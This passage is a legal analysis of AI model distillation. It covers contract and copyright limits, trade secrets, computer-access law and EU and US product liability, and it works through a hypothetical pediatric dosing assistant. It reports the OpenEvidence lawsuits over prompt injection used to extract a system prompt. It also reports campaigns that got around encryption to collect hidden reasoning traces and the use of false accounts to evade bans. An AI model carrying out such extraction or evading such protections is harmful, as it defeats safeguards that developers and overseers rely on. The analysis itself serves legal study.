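In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue that developers have had good reason to avoid court. They think copyright does not protect most model weights and outputs, which would leave a developer with little to license. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, and US copyright law may override the contract. They are more doubtful about bans on competition than about bans on harmful use. They argue that legislators should decide which uses of AI to prohibit, if any.

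In the United States, contracts mostly fall under state law, while copyright is federal. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts have disagreed for decades about when a breach-of-contract claim counts as equivalent.

*ML Genius v. Google* shows that a contract claim can fail even when a watermark provides strong evidence of copying. Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of showing lyrics copied from its pages. It had hidden a watermark in the lyrics, a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and it found the same pattern in Google's results. But Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim, because it rested on a promise not to copy the text for commercial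 purposes.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that letting X use its terms to control who could copy and sell posts owned by its users would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. He separately dismissed X's claims about access to its computers because X had not plausibly alleged any harm to them.

OpenAI's position is similar to X's because it assigns its rights in the output to the customer but still restricts how the customer uses it. But two differences favour OpenAI. Bright Data copied pages that anyone could read, while OpenAI generates each answer for an account holder who has accepted its terms. OpenAI also lets its customers copy and publish the answers, and objects only when they use them to build a competitor. Copyright law does not give an author a general right to prevent competition, so the promise not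 to build a competitor arguably covers something that copyright does not. A customer could answer that training requires copying the text, which would make this another promise not to copy for a particular purpose, like the one in the Genius case.

Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a limit on commercial use of a telephone directory even though copyright did not protect the listings. The court reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only the people who accept it. The appeals court that covers Texas took a similar view in *Taquino v. Teledyne Monarch Rubber* (1990), so SpaceXSI's choice of Texas courts may help it. OpenAI's claims for damages would usually go to an arbitrator, and a court would rarely overturn the arbitrator's view of pre-emption.

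Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore strongest against open-weight licences and terms on public web pages, and weaker against promises made for access to a paid service. It is also weaker outside the United States. OpenAI's European business customers agreed to contracts governed by Irish law, which has no equivalent to section 301. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that the owner of an unprotected database could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

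### Competition-law objections

A customer that agrees not to develop competing models has agreed not to compete with its supplier, and California law voids many agreements of this kind. However, the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that when the agreement is between businesses, judges should weigh the harm to competition against the commercial reasons for the restriction. Federal antitrust law generally takes a similar approach to restrictions suppliers place on customers.

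An upstream developer would argue that it spent billions of dollars on its model, and that a rival could cheaply copy much of what the model does by using its answers. It could add that customers can distil DeepSeek's models or Llama instead. Its critics would answer that the best models come from a few companies with similar bans, and that a general-purpose model competes with almost everything. OpenAI sells to programmers, doctors and ordinary consumers, so a customer might struggle to name a commercial language model that is clearly outside the ban. An agreement between the companies to impose these bans would be a more serious offence, but the similarity of the bans does not by itself show that they made one.

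A court would also consider how long the restriction lasts. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement listed the provisions that continue after a customer leaves, and the ban on competing models was not among them. A former customer could argue that once the agreement ended, it was free to train a competing model on answers it had saved. OpenAI could reply that collecting the answers for that purpose had already broken the agreement. The customer's argument would be weaker under SpaceXSI's contract, because any terms that are by nature meant to last continue indefinitely after it ends.

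## Copyright, trade secrets and computer access law

An upstream developer can do little under contract law against companies that never agreed to its terms. It can enforce copyrights and trade secrets against them, and computer access law forbids some ways of getting into a system. Courts have largely not tested how any of these laws applies to distillation. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) found no published trade secret decision that directly addresses it.

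### Why developers rarely own their models' answers

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose listed author was an AI system. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, training on a model's answers therefore does not infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine, because the answers are not protected by copyright.

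Ownership can vary from one answer to the next. A reply that the model composes itself, like the one about fever medicine, usually belongs to no one. In the Copyright Office's view, a prompt alone rarely gives users enough control to be the author of the result. A user who reworks the reply can own the changes, and a user who pastes in a letter for correction still owns the letter. If the model repeats a page of a novel from its training data, the page still belongs to the novelist, who might have a claim against both developers.

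The upstream developer may own text that its employees wrote, such as a system prompt or a standard safety warning, but such text makes up very little of what a downstream developer collects. The upstream developer could also claim copyright in its training data as a compilation. This claim would probably fail, as the investment firm Variant explains in its article *License to Distill*. Copyright in a compilation covers only a creative selection or arrangement, and a model's answers don't reveal which works the developer selected or how it organised them.

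The cost of building the model does not affect whether copyright protects it. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that hard work alone does not earn copyright, so a competitor could copy the listings in a telephone directory. Patents are no easier to use against distillation. Sokhansanj points out that distillation does not by itself copy a patented method, and a company that wants a patent has to publish its invention, giving up the secrecy it relies on.

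### Are a model's abilities a trade secret?

Trade secret law does not require a human author. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the upstream developer has to show three things:

1. It has information that is valuable because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.
2. It took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
3. The defendant acquired the information while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had obtained it by improper means. Using or disclosing it without consent can also qualify.

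Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a finished product to learn how it works.

A trade secret claim would avoid two of the problems with a contract claim. Acquiring a trade secret improperly is enough for liability, so the upstream developer would not have to prove that its model's answers were used in training. It could also ask for a reasonable royalty instead of proving how many customers it lost. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court could award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

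It is hard to identify a trade secret that distillation takes. Tishler thinks model weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but distillation gives the downstream developer only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can get and which customers are often free to publish. Sokhansanj therefore doubts that distillation takes a trade secret. A defendant could also argue that it paid for a product and tested it, which is ordinary reverse engineering.

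Tishler also sets out the opposing argument. The secret could be everything the model has learned, which its developer spent billions of dollars to create and offers only through a service it controls. A customer who has promised not to train a competitor is also in a different position from someone who buys a machine and takes it apart. She considers it unsettled whether breaking that promise makes the reverse engineering improper. A customer who gave a false name is easier to sue, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

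### The insurance quotes in *Compulife*

The most helpful precedent for upstream developers is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024), from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices. Anyone could get quotes from its website, but the database of rates behind the site was encrypted and included some rates that were not public. Its competitors used a bot to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, which they used on their own websites.

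In 2020, the same court had held that the whole collection could be a trade secret even if every quote was public. It added that using a bot to collect more quotes than a person could "may well be" improper. In 2024, it upheld an award of about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. The competitors had taken an unknown share of the database, but enough to pose a competitive threat.

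Distillation resembles this case in scale, but the collector takes something different. Compulife's database existed before anyone asked for a quote, and enough quotes would recreate part of it. A language model does not store a table of finished answers, and a student trained on its answers ends up with different weights. The permitted access also differs. In the 2020 ruling, the court assumed that Compulife had invited visitors to look up as many quotes as a person could. Upstream developers sell access to customers whose software sends requests automatically, so a large number of requests is not suspicious in itself, and the developers' case would have to rest mainly on the false accounts.

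The precedent is also controversial. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) described the first *Compulife* ruling as the only federal appeals court decision in more than five years to expand liability for scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. In 2024, the Eleventh Circuit stressed that scraping can be perfectly legitimate and that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work.

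### Buyers and foreign companies

Unlike a contract claim, a trade secret claim can be brought against someone who bought the information. If Anthropic sued SenseTime over the Claude conversations that SenseTime bought from vendors, Anthropic would have to show that the conversations contained a secret and that SenseTime had reason to know the vendors had obtained it improperly. That would be hard if the vendors' sources were ordinary customers who were free to share their own conversations.

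Tishler raises the more difficult case of a start-up that builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it without permission. The start-up may have had no reason to suspect this when it chose the model. A company that adopts the model after a detailed public accusation is in a weaker position, although an accusation is not proof. It is unclear whether any trade secret remains once the distilled model's weights are public.

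The federal statute applies to a foreign company if someone committed an act "in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a Chinese radio maker that had promoted its products at American trade shows. Sending prompts to American servers through American resellers might also count as such an act.

### Hidden reasoning

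In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that the analysis would change if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they were doing so. His statement about the evidence is now out of date, given the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September.

Hidden reasoning fits the definition of a trade secret much better than ordinary answers do. Customers never see it in full, so it is not generally known. OpenAI had protected it with encryption, which the people behind the campaign got around. The text also has commercial value, as OpenAI's experiment with full traces and summaries suggests. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Compulife* that defendants are not excused because they succeeded in getting around reasonable precautions. That holding counters a defence that a defendant could raise, that it only sent prompts and read what came back.

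A claim could still fail, because OpenAI would need to prove who ran the campaign, which it has linked only partly to Moonshot, and define the secret. One trace that solves a school mathematics problem reveals almost nothing of value, so OpenAI would probably have to argue that thousands of traces together show how its model solves problems. Reconstructed reasoning, such as the reasoning DeepSeek requested from Claude, is a much weaker basis for a claim because Claude would write it for any customer.

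The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical protections only when those protections guard a copyrighted work, so it probably does not cover a reasoning trace with no human author.

### OpenEvidence's lawsuits

The closest lawsuits so far concern system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give their models. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI system answers medical questions, sued Pathway Medical for trade secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract and other wrongs. It accused Pathway of using prompt injection (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access.

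OpenEvidence sued two more competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health, that June. It dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway, saying it would pursue the same allegations in another suit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*). The Pathway and Veracity suits therefore ended without a ruling on whether tricking a model counts as improper means.

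Even a win for OpenEvidence would only partly help other upstream developers, because a system prompt is a more conventional secret than anything a model generates in reply to a customer. People write the prompt in advance, and the company keeps it hidden.

### Entering without permission and misusing permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer access, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It provides for criminal penalties and private lawsuits.

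The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, was allowed to use a police database only for police work, but he used it to look up a licence plate for a private purpose. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or databases. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who is allowed to obtain the information does not break this law by doing so for a bad reason.

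A downstream developer that trains on answers obtained through an account in its own name is in much the same position as Van Buren. It may have broken the provider's terms, but the provider gave it access. Lower courts have followed this reasoning. Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer* describes a 2025 case in which a federal appeals court held that employees who broke workplace rules on computer use had not violated the Act.

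Hidden reasoning may be different, because an upstream developer could argue that the raw trace is in a part of the system that no customer is allowed to access.

### False accounts after a ban

A ban denies a particular company all access to the provider's service. If the company then returns under a false name, its access is a problem as well as its purpose.

The Second Circuit's *USA v. Cuomo* (2025) partly supports this argument. Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked. Its staff opened accounts on New York State's website in the debtors' names and started applications for unemployment benefits, which let them see the debtors' employment records. Cuomo argued that anyone could open an account. The court replied that an account gave access only to the public part of the system. To reach the records, a user had to enter a Social Security number and address, and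 Cuomo's staff had entered other people's. The court upheld his convictions and his 45-month sentence, part of which was for identity theft.

When states blocked the company's network address, the staff hid it and carried on. This looks much like what upstream developers describe, but the convictions depended instead on the false answers to an identity check. *Van Buren* had left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a written policy can too, and the Second Circuit did not need to decide that question.

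The records in *Cuomo* were also private to each debtor, whereas a false account with an AI provider usually gives access to the same service as any other account. The case therefore helps an upstream developer most if it checks its customers' identities and the banned company submits someone else's details, and less if anyone with an email address can sign up. In *United States v. Drew*, a judge threw out the conviction of a woman who had opened a false MySpace account. He did so in 2009 because the conviction would have turned a breach of contract into a crime, as Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law* recounts. Unlike the banned company, however, she had not been banned before she opened the account.

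*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer on that point. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop using the site and blocked its network addresses, but the company switched addresses and continued. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the company's access after the letter was unauthorised. The decision predates *Van Buren*, so a defendant could question whether the letter alone would still be enough.

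A developer that wins under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might not recover much money. Private claims usually require at least $5,000 of loss in a year, and the Act defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating and repairing harm to a computer system. The cost of tracing thousands of accounts would probably count, but sales lost to the student model probably would not.

The table shows how these claims apply to different ways of getting a model's output. It leaves out copyright, which would rarely help the upstream developer in any of them.

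| How the downstream developer got the output | Trade secret claim | Computer access claim |
|---|---|---|
| Own account in its true name | Weak | Very weak |
| False accounts after a ban | Arguable, but the answers may not be secret | Arguable, and stronger if it cheated an identity check |
| Bypassing protection to get hidden reasoning | Fairly strong | Arguable |
| Buying records from a vendor | Only if they contain a secret and the buyer had reason to know of improper means | Usually none against the buyer |
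| Downloading a public dataset | Very weak | None |

### The consistency objection

AI developers train on books, articles and websites, often without permission. They defend this as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Critics ask how the same companies can object when others train on their models' answers.

In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) directs this objection at the US government, arguing that Washington "can't have it both ways". On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department backed OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers. A week later, the three US agencies published their advisory against Chinese distillation.

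A downstream developer could borrow most of the reasoning in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), although it does not mention distillation. The department calls training "exceedingly transformative" because a model learns patterns from text instead of republishing it. It also argues that competition from a model's output is irrelevant to fair use unless that output closely resembles the protected text. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. She did not owe him money for every book she later sold. A student model that learns from Claude's answers and then writes its own seems to be in the same position. The student's developer arguably has a better case than Didion, since Hemingway owned his stories and usually no one owns Claude's answers.

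One possible reply is that a student model competes directly with its teacher, while a language model does something different from a newspaper. Courts do give weight to competition. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a judge rejected a fair use defence from Ross, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. Ross appealed. But the reply is awkward for AI developers, because authors say that models compete with them too. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the judge suggested that large numbers of AI-written books could harm the market for books written by people enough to defeat fair use. The Justice Department urges the court in the OpenAI case to reject that theory. If it did, developers would find it harder to argue that competition makes distillation wrong.

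A better reply separates learning from getting access. Someone may learn freely from a book, but that doesn't entitle them to break into a library or borrow books under a stolen name. On this view, the wrong is using false accounts and bypassing protections, not the training. The Justice Department's argument allows for this distinction. The department addresses only the training stage and notes that publishers can still charge AI developers for special access to paywalled material.

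In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A developer that relies on this distinction between using material and obtaining it also has to accept it when authors ask how it obtained their work.

The reply supports action against a company that lied to get access, but not the general right upstream developers want to stop an honest, paying customer from learning from the model's answers. Against that customer, the developer can rely only on the customer's promise not to do so. Many publishers also forbid AI training in their terms, so a developer that expects others to respect its own terms has to explain why it may disregard the publishers' terms. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*, calls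 this the "clean-hands" problem: a developer's moral claim is weaker if it trained its own model on data without consent.

Sokhansanj also objects to a broader right on practical grounds, arguing that a few companies would gain even more control over AI if leading developers could learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them.

### Europe and China

EU law has no general fair use rule, but it does have a database right, which the United States lacks. Under the Database Directive of 1996, a company that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, even if the database is not original. This right may not cover the answers of an upstream developer's model, because the directive defines a database as a collection of separate items that people can access individually, and a model's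 answers do not exist until someone asks for them.

The EU's highest court ruled in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that only money spent on collecting or checking existing data counts toward the EU's database right, not money spent on creating data. Generating a model's answers looks like creating data. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to show that a European subsidiary had made the database.

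Chinese law may offer upstream developers more protection. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in October 2025. Article 13 forbids a business to use fraud, evasion of technical controls or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. False accounts and bypassed encryption fit this wording well, and a Chinese judgment would reach assets in China that an American one might not. But a court would have to accept that an upstream developer "holds" an answer that its model writes on request. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they might also struggle to show that distillation had harmed them in competition there.

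## Liability for inherited flaws

Contract, copyright and trade secret law mostly settle disputes between companies. They do little for the child in the fever-medicine example, who went to hospital after a parent followed the health assistant's advice. Suppose the family's lawyers ask the teacher model the same question about the concentrated drops, and it makes the same mistake of giving the dose for the syrup. The family could seek compensation from the downstream developer, the pharmacy chain or the upstream developer.

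### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that this date corrects the original text, which started the rules a day later. The old law would still cover an assistant released in summer 2026, so suppose this one comes out in January 2027.

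Software now counts as a product even if people use it through a website, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The developer's best argument against liability is that information does not count as a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

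A court would probably treat the wrong dose as a sign of a defect in the assistant, although the point is untested. The developer could argue that the dose, like a newspaper's text, is only information. But a newspaper's text is fixed, while the assistant produces each answer by running, and the directive's preamble refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". The preamble also keeps manufacturers liable for products designed so that they can develop unexpected behaviour.

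A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and its users' needs. Pharmacies sell both syrup and drops, so a parent with the drops is a foreseeable user. Telling parents to consult a pharmacist would not be enough, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money, so a parent whom the assistant had only talked into buying an expensive medicine could not claim under it.

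### The developer, the pharmacy chain and the open-weight model

As the manufacturer, the downstream developer is liable to the child, even if it had every reason to trust the teacher model. Another company's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the child.

The pharmacy chain's liability depends largely on whose name is on the assistant. If the chain offers it under its own brand, the chain counts as a manufacturer too. If the developer's name is on it, the chain is normally a distributor. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request. If the developer is outside the EU and the chain brought the assistant to the EU market, the chain may be liable as an importer.

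The assistant also started from an open-weight model, W. If W already gave the dangerous answer, its developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but many open-weight models may not qualify. The preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute, while some model licences restrict all three. A company may also release weights to attract customers to its paid services, which could count as commercial activity. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that the exemption covers even a free tool on a business's website. If W is exempt, the downstream developer has to pay for harm caused by W's faults as well as its own.

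When several companies are liable, the child can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law.

### Are the teacher's answers a component?

The upstream developer may have far more money than the other two companies. To claim from it under the directive, the child's lawyers would have to argue that the teacher's answers are a defective component of the assistant. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into or connected to a product.

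The directive's test of consent concerns the manufacturer of the finished product, not the component maker. A component maker is liable if its component was integrated within that manufacturer's control. Here the manufacturer is the downstream developer, which chose the upstream model's answers and trained on them. The definition of a component does not require its maker to have agreed to that use, so the upstream developer's natural defence, that it never agreed to supply training data, is weaker than it sounds.

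The upstream developer has better arguments against liability. Training on the upstream model's answers changes the student model's weights, but the student usually does not contain the answers themselves. A court could compare the answers to flour in bread, since raw materials count as components even though baking transforms them, or to a textbook that an engineer studied before designing a bridge. The textbook seems closer, because the student takes information from the answers.

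A company also escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the item on the EU market. The upstream developer supplied its answers commercially, even if the customer lied about who it was, but perhaps only to a customer outside the EU.

Finally, a component maker is not liable if the fault comes from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The downstream developer instructed the teacher model to "answer briefly and confidently", which may be why it generated no questions about the product. The downstream developer's own record of batch 7 could therefore help the upstream developer.

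| What the upstream developer supplied | Is it a component of the assistant? |
|---|---|
| The weights from which the student started | Very likely |
| Live answers that the assistant fetches and passes on to parents | Likely, as a connected digital service |
| Answers sold as training data | Doubtful, though this is the best case for text |
| Answers collected in breach of its terms | Doubtful, but lack of consent does not settle it |
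| Scores for the student's answers | Very doubtful |

### Proving the claim

To claim from the downstream developer, the child has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not where the flaw came from. Under the directive, if the family presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, as poisoning is of a dosing error.

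A developer that deleted its training records before the claim may have little to disclose. The directive partly deals with this through another presumption. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works.

A court can make the developer compile existing evidence into a new document, but it probably cannot make the developer retrain the model without batch 7. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the family may struggle to get the upstream developer's logs unless it sues that company too.

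A claim against the upstream developer requires proof that the student inherited the flaw. The presumptions cover the link between the product's defect and the injury, but they do not clearly cover the earlier link between the teacher's answers and the defect. The family would probably have to prove that earlier link without a presumption.

The matching error is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks. The teacher's figure is correct for the syrup, so it appears on labels and websites, and any model that fails to ask which product is involved might give it. Suppose inheritance seems 50% likely before anyone compares the models. If 90% of students that inherited the flaw would give this figure, and 45% of other models would too, the match raises the probability of inheritance to only 67%. If the figure were unusual and only 0.9% of other models would give it, the match would raise the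 probability to 99%. The family would still need the downstream developer's training records to rule out other sources.

### National laws and the missing directive

EU countries must write the directive into their laws by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith, which found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria had only a draft on 4 December, Januschewsky reports. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country writes it into law, so a family in a late country might have to rely on the old law, which judges must read in line with the new rules as far as they can.

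Member states' laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe a Danish draft under which distributors must show they were not careless. Finland's draft would not let courts use fines to enforce disclosure orders. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden may make it easier to trigger the presumption for complex cases, which might conflict with the directive.

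If the teacher's answers are not a component, the family can sue the upstream developer only under ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient.

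### US law

In the United States, the claim would fall under state law. To win a negligence case, the child must show that a company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a foreseeable injury. Product liability can apply without carelessness, but American courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools. A dosing assistant provides information, like the book, but is also used as a tool, like the charts.

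*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was more favourable to injured users. A mother sued the company behind a chatbot app, and Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother argue that Google had supplied a defective component, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

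On this reasoning, the child's lawyers should argue that the assistant's design was defective because it gave doses without asking which product the parent had. That claim would be fairly strong against the downstream developer, which built the assistant for parents. In many states it would also succeed against the pharmacy chain as a commercial seller, although some states protect sellers that had no part in the design.

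The claim against the upstream developer is much weaker. Unlike Google in the *Garcia* allegations, the developer took no part in building the product. The family's most helpful precedent is *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), in which the California Supreme Court held that a brand-name drug maker could be liable for an inadequate warning label even to people who had taken another company's generic version. But federal law required the generic manufacturer to copy the label, so the brand-name company knew that any mistake would carry over to the generic. No law requires a developer to copy a teacher model, and the model's terms of use may forbid it. Most American courts have rejected this kind of liability even for drugs.

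The upstream developer would also argue that the downstream developer's choices broke the chain of causation. A later act usually breaks the chain only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Companies that publicly complain about distillation would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, and Anthropic has warned that distilled models may lack safeguards. But foreseeability alone does not create a duty of care, and a court could reasonably decide that the companies that trained, tested and sold a health product should be responsible for its safety.

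### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not itself entitle injured people to compensation, but it affects their claims. Courts presume that an AI assistant is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on the duties of a model provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If model W was trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning would cross the threshold at about 5 trillion. The health developer's 60,000 examples, at 500 tokens each and two passes, total 60 million tokens, less than 1/80,000 of that threshold. Computation is a poor guide to this kind of risk because a small set of examples can introduce dangerous behavior.

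The developer still has duties as the provider of the finished assistant. If the assistant is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, it counts as high-risk, and the developer must manage its risks and examine the origin and suitability of its training data. If the pharmacy chain puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it, the chain takes over the provider's duties, and the developer must cooperate. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The later date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

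The Act requires the upstream developer to give technical information to companies that build its model into their systems. A downstream developer that only trains on the model's answers has not built the model in, so it probably cannot demand this information. The Act therefore gives the upstream developer almost no duties towards the people who use a student model.

### What responsibility clauses can do

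Upstream developers also try to limit their responsibility by contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood on 6 November 2025. Pairs of readers answered 59 questions about each service. All six made users solely responsible for outputs, and none accepted liability for them. None promised accurate answers or explained how users could meet their responsibilities. The researchers object that users control neither the model nor the hidden instructions companies add to users' prompts.

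Such clauses can determine which company bears the loss. Suppose the health developer pays the child €300,000 and asks the upstream developer for half. If the health developer had accepted terms that made it responsible for all outputs, the upstream developer would have a strong defence. Some business terms go further and require the customer to cover the provider's costs if a third party sues the provider.

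The clauses do not bind the child, who never agreed to them. The directive also forbids any contract that limits a company's liability to an injured person, so the pharmacy chain could not protect itself with terms on its website. American courts generally refuse to let sellers of new products disclaim liability for personal injury. A clause can still be useful as evidence, as when a ban on distillation supports the upstream developer's argument that it had no part in making the assistant.

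The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a small company that supplied a software component. The pharmacy chain could agree to this if the health developer is a small start-up and the assistant is part of the chain's own software, but the child could still sue either company. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because existing contract law made it unnecessary.

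### A trait that no filter could have caught

Suppose the developer's training data contained no answers about doses, and the assistant picked up its habit from thousands of harmless texts, as the experiments on hidden traits suggest is possible. In the EU, the developer could try the development risk defence, but it would have to prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

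The defence would probably fail. It depends on whether anyone could have found the defect in the product, and filtering the training data is only one way to look. A tester could also have asked the finished assistant about the drops. The defence would be more plausible for a trait that appears only under a rare combination of prompts. Even then, a developer that could still update the assistant after release could not rely only on what scientists knew at the release date, because the directive also takes the later period into account. Germany has kept the defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

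A developer that had tested thoroughly could win an American negligence case because it had not been careless. If the court also refused to treat the assistant as a product, the child might receive nothing.

### A permitted teacher with a known flaw

Suppose the upstream developer sells the teacher's answers as training data and knows from its own tests that the teacher often gives doses without asking about the product, but doesn't tell the downstream developer.

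The downstream developer remains liable to the child even though the upstream developer stayed silent, but it has a much better chance of recovering its losses from the upstream developer. A clause that disclaims quality may cover unknown errors, but courts are usually reluctant to let a company use one to avoid liability for deliberate concealment.

The child's own claim against the upstream developer is also stronger, particularly if the developer praised the teacher model's safety. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. A student at his next school said he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the officials, even though she had never read their letters, because their praise was misleading when it left out the complaints. A company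 that advertises its model as safe for medical use while hiding a known dosing fault is in a similar position. A company that makes no claims about medical safety is harder to sue, because the court did not impose a general duty to disclose.

### Answers altered on purpose

An upstream developer might also make its model's answers less useful to a suspected distiller. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing such safeguards and that they would not affect legitimate customers. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude's terms mentioned degrading the service after a violation but did not explain what this meant. Neither statement shows that Anthropic gives anyone false information.

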